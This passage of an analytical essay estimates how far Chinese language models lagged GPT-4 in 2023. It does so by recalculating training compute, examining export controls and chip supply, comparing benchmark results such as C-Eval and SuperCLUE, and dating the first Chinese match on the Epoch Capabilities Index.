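The ratio needs a small correction, which makes it larger. Wu and colleagues multiplied parameters and tokens by eight instead of six. To save memory, their computers threw away intermediate results and calculated them again when needed, which added about two operations per parameter per token. Those were real operations, but they taught the model nothing extra. Estimates for other models usually leave them out, and without them Yuan 1.0 comes to:

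6 × 245.73 billion × 180 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP

On that basis, GPT-4 used about 79 times as much training compute as Yuan 1.0. Counted the same way, Yuan 1.0 also used somewhat less compute than GPT-3, which OpenAI had announced 17 months earlier. Without this correction, the Yuan paper gives the larger figure to Yuan 1.0, at 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days compared with 3,640 for GPT-3.

The GPT-4 figure is the less certain part of the ratio. OpenAI has never published it, and Epoch estimated it from the chips and training time, labelling the result low-precision. But even if the estimate were three times too high, GPT-4 would still have used at least 20 times as much compute as Yuan 1.0. A stronger objection is that Yuan 1.0 was already 17 months old when GPT-4 came out, and someone in China may have trained a model with much more compute in the meantime.

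### Ding and Xiao's 26 models, recalculated

Ding and Xiao's survey covers most of that interval. Its conclusion of "not far behind" rested partly on parameter counts, although it also mentions Chinchilla, the best reason to distrust those counts. Its compute figures are a better guide, but several need correcting.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Survey's figure (FLOP) | Recalculated (FLOP) | GPT-4's compute as a multiple |
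|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | April 2021 | 207 billion | 5.8 × 10²² | 5.0 × 10²² for 40 billion tokens; 5.1 × 10²³ for about 400 billion | 420, or 41 |
| ERNIE 3.0 | July 2021 | 10 billion | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10²² | About 930 |
| M6-10T | October 2021 | 10 trillion (mixture of experts) | 5.5 × 10²¹ | At most 5.5 × 10²² | At least 380 |
| Yuan 1.0 | October 2021 | 245 billion | 4.1 × 10²³ | 2.7 × 10²³ | 79 |
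| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | December 2021 | 260 billion | 4.2 × 10²² in the table; 3.1 × 10²³ in the text | Uncertain; 4.7 × 10²³ if trained on as much text as GPT-3 | 45, on that assumption |
| GLM-130B | August 2022 | 130 billion | 4.6 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ | 67 |

The survey gives two figures for the compute used to train Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, and they differ by a factor of seven. The higher one, in the main text, is 3,634 petaFLOP/s-days, based on 28 days of training on 2,048 V100 chips. This equals 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, which matches GPT-3's total to three digits because *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* gives the 28 days and 2,048 chips as the requirements for training GPT-3. Baidu was still training Titan at the time. The lower figure, in the survey's table, would mean that Titan had been trained on only about 27 billion tokens, which is possible for an unfinished model. If Baidu later trained it on 300 billion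 tokens, as GPT-3 was, the total would be 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

The other errors are simpler. The table's training compute figure for ERNIE 3.0, a smaller model that set a record on an English benchmark, is nearly 10,000 times too low for the 375 billion training tokens listed beside it. The error for Yuan 1.0 seems to come from rounding a petaFLOP/s-day up to 10²⁰ FLOP. The GLM-130B error matters more because that was the strongest open Chinese model of 2022. The survey lists 96 A100 chips, but the Tsinghua group used 96 servers with eight chips each and trained the model on 400 billion tokens, so the survey's compute figure is almost seven times too low.

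The corrections go in both directions, but the result is fairly consistent. By the end of 2022, a few Chinese developers had trained models at about the scale of GPT-3, and none in the survey had clearly gone far beyond it. Alibaba had cut the training of PLUG, a 27-billion-parameter model, from a planned 120 days to 35.

Google trained PaLM, its largest language model of 2022, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times GPT-3's total, and GPT-4 then used eight times as much as PaLM. Describing Chinese developers as "not far behind" was therefore reasonable if the comparison was with GPT-3, doubtful if it was with PaLM, and wrong if it was with GPT-4.

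### Growth since 2021 and the Chinese models of 2023

Training compute grew more slowly in China than elsewhere. Epoch AI compared language models from among the ten largest training runs at each date, inside and outside China, using data up to January 2025. Since late 2021, compute had grown by a factor of 2.9 a year in the Chinese group and 4.8 in the other. The rates were 3.1 and 4.2 when only the largest model at each date was counted, and another way of fitting the Chinese trend raises it to 3.5. The gap was widening in all these versions, although Epoch warns that its coverage of Chinese models may be less complete.

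These rates also give a rough estimate of the typical gap in March 2023. At the beginning of 2025, the Chinese trend would take about two years to reach the other trend's current level, which is a factor of about 8 at 2.9 times a year. The gap had been widening by a factor of 4.8 ÷ 2.9, or about 1.7, each year, so 22 months earlier it would have been a factor of between 3 and 4, or a little over a year of growth at the Chinese rate.

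A factor of 3 or 4 is far smaller than the 40 to 80 in the table, mainly because GPT-4 was also far ahead of other American models. In early 2023, leading Chinese developers may have been only about a year behind a typical leading American laboratory in compute, but they were much further behind OpenAI, whose model the pause letter used as its limit.

During 2023, most of the Chinese models whose training compute outsiders could estimate were still small compared with GPT-4. Rahman, Owen and You (*Tracking large-scale AI models*, 2024) found 81 models worldwide that had used more than 10²³ FLOP by the end of March 2024. Of these, 43 were American and 19 Chinese, and about half of the 81 dated from 2023. Twelve of the Chinese models could be downloaded, including versions of Alibaba's Qwen and models from the start-ups Baichuan and DeepSeek. Most downloadable models from all countries had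 used between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, 21 to 210 times less than GPT-4. All twelve Chinese models had trained on trillions of tokens, so their developers had evidently learned from the Chinchilla result. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 3 trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, not much less than Yuan 1.0 took, but uses that compute more effectively.

Downloadable models are the easiest to count, while a company that sells access to its best model has reason to keep its details private. Rahman and colleagues list another 86 models that may have been trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, but whose developers disclosed too little to confirm it. These could include a model from a large Chinese training run.

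At least one Chinese developer did get close to GPT-4's scale soon afterwards. Epoch AI estimates that GLM-4, which Zhipu released in January 2024, used 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little over half of GPT-4's total. Zhipu must have done much of that training in 2023. GLM-4 used about 40 times the compute of GLM-130B, released 17 months earlier, which is far more than the trend of 2.9 times a year would predict. In March 2023, extending that trend from Yuan 1.0 would have suggested that China would reach GPT-4's compute in late 2025. GLM-4 came out within ten months of GPT-4, but about four months after a six-month pause starting in March 2023 would have ended.

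### Chips and the export controls

Whether a Chinese company could have moved faster depends on the chips it could get, and most of those came from Nvidia, the American company whose processors dominate AI training. The developers of only three of Ding and Xiao's 26 models explicitly reported training them without Nvidia hardware. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that, of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024, over 90% were trained on Western chips. Before the export controls, Nvidia held about 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips.

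The American government tried to exploit this dependence in October 2022. Its new export controls barred sales to China of chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. The ban covered the A100, Nvidia's standard chip for large training runs, and its faster successor, the H100. The controls also restricted the machinery Chinese factories would need to make substitutes.

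By the time of the pause letter, five months later, the controls had probably not done much to stop a determined company. A100s already in Chinese data centres stayed there, and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that founded DeepSeek in 2023, had stockpiled about 10,000 before the controls. Nvidia also introduced a version for the Chinese market, the A800, which calculated as fast as the A100 but exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Thousands of chips constantly exchange results in a large training run, so slower connections leave them idle more often. Training was therefore more expensive, but still possible. The US government did not ban the A800 until October 2023, after a six-month pause starting in March would have ended.

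A rough calculation shows what such a stock could do. An A100 performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, and Inspur's engineers reached 45% of top speed on the cluster that trained Yuan 1.0. If a company could do as well with 10,000 A100s, GPT-4's compute would take it:

2.1 × 10²⁵ ÷ (10,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.45) ≈ 15 million seconds, or 173 days

That is just under six months. The same run would take over two years on 2,128 A100s, the number in Inspur's cluster. A hardware shortage alone therefore does not rule out a Chinese company matching GPT-4 during a pause, at least if it is one of the few with very large stocks of chips.

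This was still unlikely. The 173-day estimate assumes that training starts on the first day, runs at an efficiency that is harder to reach on a bigger cluster, and has no setbacks. It also leaves out preparation. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that AI companies, including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu, spend more compute on experiments than on final training runs. A developer whose largest run had been on the scale of GPT-3 would have needed many such experiments before committing all its chips to one run for half a year.

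Chinese chips offered little relief, although they were quite good on paper. Huawei's Ascend 910, from 2019, could do about twice as many operations a second as Nvidia's V100, and in 2022 the Chinese company Biren announced the BR100, which was slightly faster than Nvidia's H100. But Biren depended on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and the export restrictions kept the BR100 off the market.

Huawei could produce chips, but not enough. Even in 2024, it reportedly made only 200,000 of its newer Ascend 910B chips, while roughly a million Nvidia chips entered China legally. Developers also complained that Huawei's software crashed often and was poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman date the first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware to January 2024. That seems wrong, because PanGu-α was trained on Huawei's chips almost three years earlier. So developers could train a large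 model on Chinese chips in 2023, but few chose to.

### What DeepSeek-V3 did with less compute

The comparisons above assume that matching GPT-4 takes as much training compute as GPT-4 used, 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute needed later fell, so judging a newer model by compute alone can understate its capability. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, was trained with 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-4's compute. Yet the March 2025 version of V3 scores clearly higher than the original GPT-4 on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks.

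V3 also shows how much the use of compute had changed since 2021. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, but it uses only about 37 billion for each token, less than a sixth as many as Yuan 1.0. Yet dividing V3's compute by 6 × 37 billion gives about 15 trillion tokens of training text, more than 80 times what Inspur used for Yuan 1.0.

If the sixfold reduction in compute over two years came at a steady rate, it was about 2.5-fold a year, or 1.6-fold over a six-month pause. A Chinese developer would then have needed about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match GPT-4 by September 2023. This estimate may be a little high, because V3 did better than GPT-4, and just matching GPT-4 would have taken less compute. Still, 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 40 times what the Tsinghua group used to train GLM-130B.

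Copying could have further reduced the compute needed to keep up. Epoch AI distinguishes three ways for a laboratory with a tenth of a rival's compute to do so: inventing better methods, reproducing the rival's methods, and distillation, which means training on the outputs of the rival's model. Epoch doubts that inventing methods favours the laboratory with less compute, since testing them takes compute too. Reproducing methods can be quick; a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months. But the laboratory must then do its own training run, which may take months more. Distillation looks the most promising, and Epoch tentatively guesses that it reduces the compute needed several-fold, though probably not tenfold.

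If distillation had cut the 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to a third in 2023, a developer with 10,000 A100s could have finished the final run in about five weeks instead of 15. But most of the evidence for such savings comes from 2025, when laboratories had far stronger models to distil from and much more practice at distillation. In April 2023, GPT-4 had been on sale for a month, and OpenAI did not offer it in China.

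## Comparing test scores from 2023

In tests from the spring and summer of 2023, the best Chinese models ranged from well below GPT-3.5 to about level with it, and GPT-4 was clearly ahead of them all. The exception was a public leaderboard where a Chinese model passed GPT-4 in June, less than four months after GPT-4 came out. If that model really was better than GPT-4, the critics of the pause letter were right.

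### How to read a benchmark comparison

It matters who ran a test, because a developer can try its own model under several conditions and publish only the best result. An outsider has less reason to do this. It also matters who marked the answers. A computer can mark multiple-choice questions, but a person or another model has to judge answers to open questions.

Then there is the language. A test in Chinese, especially one about Chinese history or law, favours a model trained largely on Chinese text.

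Dates help readers judge the risk of contamination. Questions written after a model was trained cannot have been in its training data, though they can end up in the training data for the next version.

The last thing to check is what a model would score by guessing. Suppose it knows the answer to a fraction k of the questions and picks at random among four options for the rest. Its score s is then k + (1 − k)/4, which rearranges to:

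k = (s − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

A score of 40% therefore corresponds to answering 20% of the questions correctly without guessing, and a score of 70% to answering 60%. The second corrected score is three times the first, though the raw scores differ by a factor of less than two. The formula is only approximate, because a model with partial knowledge of a subject can often rule out one or two options before guessing.

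### Z-Bench

In March 2023 ZhenFund, a Chinese venture capital firm, published the questions its staff used to assess new chatbots. The set, *Z-Bench* (2023), has 300 questions in Chinese, divided into basic, advanced and specialist abilities. Its compilers called themselves "muggles" and said they were not aiming for academic rigour. They worried that developers would optimize their models for the standard academic tests, but publishing Z-Bench exposed it to the same risk.

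In May ZhenFund tested ten models on a slightly enlarged set of 311 questions, counting only each model's first answer. *How Fast is the Progress of Domestic Large-Scale Models* (2023) gives GPT-4 95% and GPT-3.5 92% on basic abilities. Three Chinese models scored 70% or more: SenseTime's SenseChat, iFlytek's Spark and a 130-billion-parameter version of ChatGLM, the chatbot from Tsinghua University and Zhipu. A model that scores 70% makes six times as many mistakes as GPT-4 and nearly four times as many as GPT-3.5.

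Ernie Bot did much worse. The version Baidu launched in March scored 38% on basic abilities, while MOSS, a small open model from Fudan University, scored 44%. After an update on 27 April, Ernie Bot's score on factual questions rose from 5 to 9 out of 19. The bot also improved somewhat in coding and specialist knowledge, but little elsewhere.

Z-Bench doesn't measure the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 well, because both scored near the top of its basic scale. On a test this small, the three-point difference between them could be luck. The gap of more than 20 points between the best Chinese models and GPT-3.5 is too large to be luck, even with amateur markers. The questions had also been public for two months, while Baidu and Zhipu were updating their models. If any questions had leaked into training data, this would probably have helped the Chinese developers and made the gap look smaller than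 it was.

The detailed results show where the Chinese models were weak. SenseChat got full marks on several kinds of conversation and text processing, but Spark, which ZhenFund praised for its mathematics, solved only 17 of 44 problems. ChatGLM scored only 15 out of 37 on logical reasoning, though that was more than double its score in March.

### C-Eval and the correction for guessing

Huang, Bai and colleagues (2023) built a more careful test in *C-EVAL*. It has 13,948 multiple-choice questions in Chinese, covering 52 subjects from middle-school biology to the professional exams for accountants and doctors. To reduce contamination, the researchers mostly avoided national exams, whose questions are widely available online, and used mock exams and papers from individual schools and universities. Many of these were in PDF or Word files, which are less likely than ordinary web pages to end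 up in training text. The researchers also kept the answers to the test questions secret.

Each prompt contained five worked examples before the question and required only a letter in reply. The table shows the May 2023 results for the whole test and for a hard subset of eight subjects in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with and without the correction for guessing.

| Model | All subjects | Corrected | Hard subset | Corrected |
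|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.7% | 58% | 54.9% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 54.4% | 39% | 41.4% | 22% |
| MiniMax | 49.0% | 32% | 27.3% | 3% |
| GLM-130B | 40.3% | 20% | 30.3% | 7% |
| LLaMA-65B | 38.8% | 18% | 31.7% | 9% |

MiniMax, from the start-up of the same name, was the best Chinese model in the test. Its raw score was 71% of GPT-4's, but only 55% after the correction. GLM-130B, the strongest open Chinese model of 2022, barely beat LLaMA-65B, an American model from Meta trained on only a little Chinese text.

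The conference version of Huang and colleagues' paper, published later that year, drops MiniMax and adds scores without the worked examples, which is why other figures are in circulation. Without the examples, GPT-4 gets 66.4% and GLM-130B gets 44.0%. Mixing the two sets of scores would shrink the gap between the two models by almost four points.

The more serious weakness is that both versions omit Ernie Bot, Spark and Alibaba's Qianwen, because the researchers had no authorization to test them and publish the results. The only Chinese models C-Eval covered in May were therefore those that outsiders could freely use. On Z-Bench, at least, Ernie Bot was no better than the rest, but Spark was among the leaders.

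### Why losing in Chinese is telling

If a Chinese model trails GPT-4 on a test in English, its developer may simply have given it less English to read. That explanation fails when it trails in Chinese, on exams written for Chinese students. OpenAI had not specially adapted GPT-4 to Chinese, yet it beat MiniMax by almost 20 points. The gap in general ability was probably wider than that. The reverse also holds, so a Chinese model that draws level in Chinese may still be behind overall. (The same caution applies to MERA, a Russian-language benchmark.)

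Later tests show how much results can depend on the language of the test. HKU Business School's *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models* ranked Ernie Bot 4 first for tasks in Chinese, but found GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's improved GPT-4, clearly ahead in English. Li's claim that Ernie 4.0 was not inferior in any respect to GPT-4 was therefore easier to defend in Chinese than in English. In a 2024 Tsinghua University test of 14 models, which Le describes in *Baidu and Zhipu AI's large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings*, Chinese models also did better at Chinese-language tasks but lagged behind foreign ones in most abilities.

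The home advantage is visible in the C-Eval results by subject. MiniMax beat ChatGPT on Mao Zedong Thought by 73.5% to 60.7% and on modern Chinese history by 70.1% to 62.8%, but trailed it by 12.3 points in science and engineering. A model can answer a question about the Long March if its training text covered the subject, and MiniMax's presumably covered it more than ChatGPT's did. GPT-4 still scored about eight points higher than MiniMax across the humanities as a whole.

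The hard subset largely removes this advantage. A typical question gives the equation of a surface and asks for an integral over it. Unless that exact problem was in the training text, the model has to work through several steps, and one mistake usually spoils the answer. MiniMax's 27.3% is hardly better than guessing. When the researchers told the models to reason step by step before answering, GPT-4 rose slightly to 56.8% and MiniMax fell to exactly 25%. (For most other subjects they could not report a step-by-step score for MiniMax at all, because its service withdrew any answer that mentioned a politician or another sensitive topic.)

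In May 2023, the best Chinese model in this test could recall many facts but could hardly solve unfamiliar problems in university mathematics. This weakness was a problem for any developer hoping to match GPT-4 by September. Training on more Chinese text improves a model's knowledge of China, but it is much less clear that it would have fixed the weakness in mathematics.

### How ChatGLM2 passed GPT-4

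Six weeks later, C-Eval seemed to show the opposite. Its organizers kept a public table of results that developers could add to. *Leaderboard*, a copy from July 2023, lists Tsinghua and Zhipu's new model, ChatGLM2, first with 71.1% and GPT-4 second with 68.7%. Tsinghua and Zhipu had submitted ChatGLM2's result on 25 June. Five other Chinese models also scored above ChatGPT, which no Chinese model had beaten in May.

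Chance can't explain ChatGLM2's 2.4-point lead over GPT-4, because with more than 12,000 test questions it would typically move a score by only about half a point. But the lead is about as large as the difference that five worked examples in the prompt made to GPT-4's score. The organizers tested GPT-4 with standard prompts, while Tsinghua and Zhipu were free to look for the prompts that best suited their model.

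ChatGLM2 also led only in some subjects. It was nine points ahead of GPT-4 in the humanities and four in social science, but about three behind in science and engineering and five behind on the hard subset. At most, it had passed GPT-4 in the kind of knowledge that Chinese exams test. Its 50% on the hard subset is still remarkable, because corrected for guessing it is 33%, well above ChatGPT's 22%. Either Chinese models had improved enormously at reasoning in six weeks or something else had raised the score.

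Contamination is one possibility. The organizers had kept the answers secret, but developers needed the questions to submit anything. Many of the original mock exams were online with their answers, and a developer could also have trained on answers from GPT-4. Researchers sometimes check for memorization by showing a model the four options without the question. If it still picks the right one far more than a quarter of the time, it has probably seen the test. But this check requires access to the model, so it can't be done with only a table of scores.

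A developer can also train for a test without cheating, by feeding its model large numbers of other Chinese exam questions. The model does get better at exams, but the improvement may not carry over to anything else. Baidu had benefited from similar training in July 2021, when its ERNIE 3.0 took first place on SuperGLUE, a set of English reading and reasoning tasks. It scored 90.6%, just above the human baseline of 89.8% and well above GPT-3's score of about 72%. But SuperGLUE supplies practice material for each task, and Baidu had trained its model on it, while OpenAI had shown GPT-3 only a few examples. ERNIE 3.0 was better at those tasks, but it had only 10 billion parameters and could not match GPT-3 as a general-purpose writer, so its record did not mean that China had overtaken OpenAI.

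The results were also self-submitted. C-Eval's *Leaderboard* puts an asterisk next to models that its own team tested, and ChatGLM2 has none because its developers ran the test themselves and uploaded the answers for marking. Developers could submit as often as they liked and choose which results to publish, so they could use the scores to adjust their models and show only the best one. There is no evidence that Tsinghua or Zhipu did anything improper, but no outsider had confirmed the result.

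Finally, some of the progress may have been real. Dong and the rest of the ChatGLM team later reported that the smallest ChatGLM2, with 6 billion parameters, had improved on its predecessor by 23% on MMLU, an English test, and by 571% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They attributed the gains to more and better training data. The GSM8K figure is less dramatic than it looks, because the older model's score could rise almost sevenfold only if it started below 15%. Still, a developer that had trained its model only for C-Eval would not have expected large gains on two English tests.

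On 19 July the software company APUS submitted AiLMe-100B with a score of 55.3% on the hard subset, slightly above GPT-4's. By then even the questions meant to test reasoning no longer separated GPT-4 from the models that came after it on this leaderboard. Yet that same month Dong, whose own team held first place, was telling audiences that the team's research was still a generation behind. This suggests that Dong did not consider the leaderboard a fair measure.

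### Blind votes by users

One way to avoid contamination is to let people ask their own questions, so that there is no fixed list for a model to memorize. Chatbot Arena, a website launched in the spring of 2023 by a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, shows each visitor answers from two anonymous models. The visitor picks the better answer and only then learns which models wrote them. Because the models are anonymous, voters' national loyalty should not affect the result. The site turns the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a 200-point lead means that the stronger model should win about three times in four. ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* describes how, by 2024, another benchmark, SuperCLUE, had its scores checked against Arena's by its developers.

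The Arena is of limited help, though, in judging Chinese models from 2023. ZhenFund was pleased with ChatGLM-6B's results there in early May, but that was a small downloadable model, and its results give little idea of how the best Chinese systems compared with GPT-4. Most of the site's users also wrote in English.

*SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) collected 9,900 votes on a similar site in Chinese, starting in mid-May. MiniMax won or tied 86.7% of its comparisons, slightly more than Claude-instant, the lighter model from the American company Anthropic, but even the weakest model won or tied 69%. If all the models appeared about equally often, around 60% of the votes must have been ties. RWKV-world-7B, which did worse than guessing on multiple-choice questions, won or tied 80%. Evidently many users asked things that almost any chatbot could answer, so blind votes like these are fair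 but do not distinguish well between models. They also could not show how far ahead GPT-4 was, because it was not on the site.

### Open questions and fresh questions

Xu and colleagues also ran a more demanding test, with 300 open questions modelled on what their users asked and a follow-up to each. They had GPT-4 compare every answer with ChatGPT's. They also turned the 300 opening questions into multiple-choice ones. In that form, seven of the eight Chinese models scored between 55% and 61%, and GPT-4 scored 71%. In open form, the same seven won or tied against ChatGPT 22% to 58% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 95% of the time. Models with similar multiple-choice scores can be very different to use, which is a reason to distrust any ranking based on C-Eval alone.

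The gap between MiniMax and GPT-4 widened on follow-up questions. MiniMax won or tied 65% of the time on opening questions but 47% on follow-ups, while GPT-4 stayed at 95%. Ernie Bot's overall figure was 50%. Since that includes ties, it lost about half the time and won no more often than it lost. This result does not support Baidu's claim in June to have overtaken ChatGPT, unless Xu and colleagues tested an older version of Ernie Bot.

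GPT-4 was scoring a test in which it also competed, which is a fair objection. Xu and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters. The Chinese project LLMEval (2023) allows a second check, because it published both human and GPT-4 marks for 20 models. GPT-4's marks were generous, but they did not favour its own answers. They put it 7.3 points ahead of Spark, the best Chinese model in the test, while the human marks put it 8.7 points ahead.

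LLMEval is also useful for judging the C-Eval leaderboard, because it used 480 new questions, compiled that summer, which developers had little chance to prepare for. The questions covered 12 university subjects. About a third were open questions, and the rest also carried marks for the explanation.

| Model | C-Eval, all subjects | SuperCLUE, multiple choice | SuperCLUE, open: won or tied against ChatGPT | LLMEval, human marks out of 100 |
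|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 68.7% | 70.7% | 94.6% | 86.7 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 54.4% | Not listed | Used for comparison | 80.7 |
| Spark | Not tested | 55.7% | 48.9% | 78.1 |
| Baichuan-13B | 53.6% | Not tested | Not tested | 77.5 (chat version) |
| MiniMax | 49.0% | 60.7% | 57.9% | 77.5 |
| InternLM-7B | 52.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 66.5 |
| ChatGLM2-6B | 51.7% | 57.7% | 36.5% | 67.1 |
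| Ernie Bot | Not tested | 56.7% | 50.5% | Not tested |

Baichuan-13B, InternLM-7B and ChatGLM2-6B had nearly the same scores on C-Eval, all within three points of ChatGPT. On LLMEval's new questions, Baichuan-13B was still within about three points of ChatGPT, but the other two fell roughly 14 points behind. The C-Eval leaderboard had therefore overstated the ability of some Chinese models but not others. These scores do not show whether InternLM-7B and ChatGLM2-6B were trained on the C-Eval questions themselves or only on similar ones, since either would produce this pattern. The comparison also does not directly test the ChatGLM2 that beat GPT-4. That was probably a larger model, because ChatGLM2-6B has its own line on the leaderboard and Dong (2023) lists versions of up to 130 billion parameters.

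The same results also show real progress. ChatGLM2-6B did slightly better on LLMEval than the older ChatGLM with 130 billion parameters, more than 20 times its size. It did somewhat worse than the larger model on SuperCLUE's open questions, but that is still a respectable result given its size. Zhipu and Tsinghua were quickly learning to get more out of a given number of parameters, even if they were not as close to GPT-4 as the leaderboard implied.

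LLMEval's marks make the gaps look small because they include points for fluency, which nearly every model earned. The weakest of the 20 models scored 63, and GPT-4 was only six points above GPT-3.5. Spark, Baichuan and MiniMax were about three points below GPT-3.5. A Chinese developer at that level in July would have had less than three months to match GPT-4 before a six-month pause ended. But outsiders can test only what a company lets them use, so these results would not include a much better model still in training that summer.

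## Measuring China's lag in months from the later record

The most direct way to measure the lag is to find the date when a Chinese model first reached GPT-4's level. Nobody could do that in March 2023, but it is possible now. The best estimate is about 14 months. Different readings of the evidence give lags from seven to 21 months, all longer than the proposed pause.

This method avoids most of the problems with the other methods. It does not depend on what Robin Li or Zhou Hongyi chose to say in public, and it fully counts the gains of a developer that got more out of fewer chips. But it requires a common scale, because developers in 2023 and 2024 often ran different tests, and the newer models scored close to the maximum on many of the older tests.

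### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins many tests

Epoch AI built such a scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines many benchmarks so that models remain comparable even after individual benchmarks can no longer distinguish between them. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its staff co-wrote it, but Epoch runs the index independently.

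The technique, item response theory, comes from schools, where examiners use it to compare pupils who took different tests. Suppose Ann took an easy test, Ben took a hard one and Carol took both. Carol's two marks indicate how much harder Ben's test was, so an examiner can compare Ben with Ann. Epoch AI does this for hundreds of models at once, with benchmarks as the tests. Its *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models.

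Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links a model's capability C to its expected score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how sharply it separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For a single score p, the formula rearranges to:

C = D + ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ α

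Two of Epoch's benchmarks, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. If one model scores 59% on WeirdML and another scores 72% on ARC-AGI, then:

First model: 145.4 + 0.364 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 150

Second model: 145.4 + 0.944 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 150

The two models took different tests and got quite different scores, but their estimated capabilities are equal. In practice, a computer estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty and slope together from all the scores. It doesn't use release dates or training compute, so the method doesn't assume that Chinese models lag or that newer models are better.

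The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Small differences mean little, since the first model's estimate would have risen by one point if it had scored 61% on WeirdML instead of 59%. When Epoch measures the gap between countries, it treats models within one point of each other as equal, which seems sensible.

### The first Chinese match to GPT-4

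Using data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The longest gap was for GPT-4, which no Chinese model passed until May 2024, according to Epoch's note on its method.

The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.8, with an interval from 118.6 to 130.4. These are the main Chinese models to compare with it:

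| Model | Developer | Released | Score | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-7B | Baichuan | June 2023 | 85.6 | 40.2 behind |
| Qwen-14B | Alibaba | September 2023 | 111.8 | 13.9 behind |
| Yi-34B | 01.AI | November 2023 | 117.3 | 8.5 behind |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 7 May 2024 | 125.5 | 0.2 behind |
| Qwen2-72B | Alibaba | 7 June 2024 | 125.3 | 0.5 behind |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 19 September 2024 | 129.3 | 3.5 ahead |

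DeepSeek-V2 is the first Chinese model to come within a point of GPT-4, though it matched GPT-4 rather than passing it. It came out 420 days (13.8 months) after GPT-4.

Epoch's data lists Alibaba's Qwen Plus with a publication date of February 2024 and a score of 130.8, but the versions listed under that name date from 2025, so the score isn't evidence of what Alibaba had in February 2024. A reader who sorts the data by date could be misled into putting the match three months earlier.

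At the end of September 2023, when a six-month pause would have ended, the best Chinese model with a score was Qwen-14B, 14 points below GPT-4. The top of Qwen-14B's interval, 118.0, is below the bottom of GPT-4's. On a benchmark where GPT-4 scores 50%, Qwen-14B would be expected to score about 25% if the benchmark had WeirdML's shallow slope, and 5% if it had ARC-AGI's steeper one.

The index also offers a check on the people who described the gap in late 2023. Yi-34B scores slightly higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind the free ChatGPT, which has 116.6. That fits Dou Dejing's remark in December that China's top models had reached the level of GPT-3.5. (Epoch's figure for GPT-3.5 Turbo covers several versions, some of them later than the original, so the fit is only approximate.)

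### How far the date could move

The first doubt is about GPT-4's own score, because its interval is almost 12 points wide. If GPT-4's true level was at the lower edge, 118.6, DeepSeek-V2 would still be the first match, because Yi-34B (November 2023) falls 1.3 points short of that level, just outside Epoch's one-point allowance. If it was at the upper edge, the first match would come much later, with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, because Qwen2.5-72B just misses.

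Yi-34B's interval, from 108.2 to 122.3, overlaps GPT-4's. The two models could have been equal, which would put the lag at under eight months, but only if GPT-4 is near the bottom of its range and Yi-34B is near the top of its own.

The second doubt is that the scores can change, because Epoch AI estimates them jointly and new results for one model can shift the others. In a table that Epoch published with an analysis of open-weight models in mid-2026, GPT-4 scores 126.0 and DeepSeek-V2 scores 124.4, so they are no longer within a point of each other. The first Chinese model to match GPT-4 is then Qwen2-72B, released a month after DeepSeek-V2. Yi-34B's interval is also narrower in that table, and its upper end (121.4) is just below the lower end of GPT-4's (121.5).

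| How one reads the record | First Chinese match | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overlapping intervals count as a match, 2025 scores | Yi-34B, 2 November 2023 | 7.7 months |
| Epoch's one-point rule, 2025 scores | DeepSeek-V2, 7 May 2024 | 13.8 months |
| The same, with GPT-4 at the lower edge of its interval | DeepSeek-V2, 7 May 2024 | 13.8 months |
| Epoch's one-point rule, mid-2026 scores | Qwen2-72B, 7 June 2024 | 14.8 months |
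| Strictly higher score, either table | Qwen2.5-72B, 19 September 2024 | 18.2 months |
| One-point rule, 2025 scores, with GPT-4 at the upper edge | DeepSeek-V3, 26 December 2024 | 21.5 months |

The choice of GPT-4 version doesn't change the date. OpenAI's June 2023 version scores 121.7, four points lower than the March one, but Yi-34B still scores well below that.

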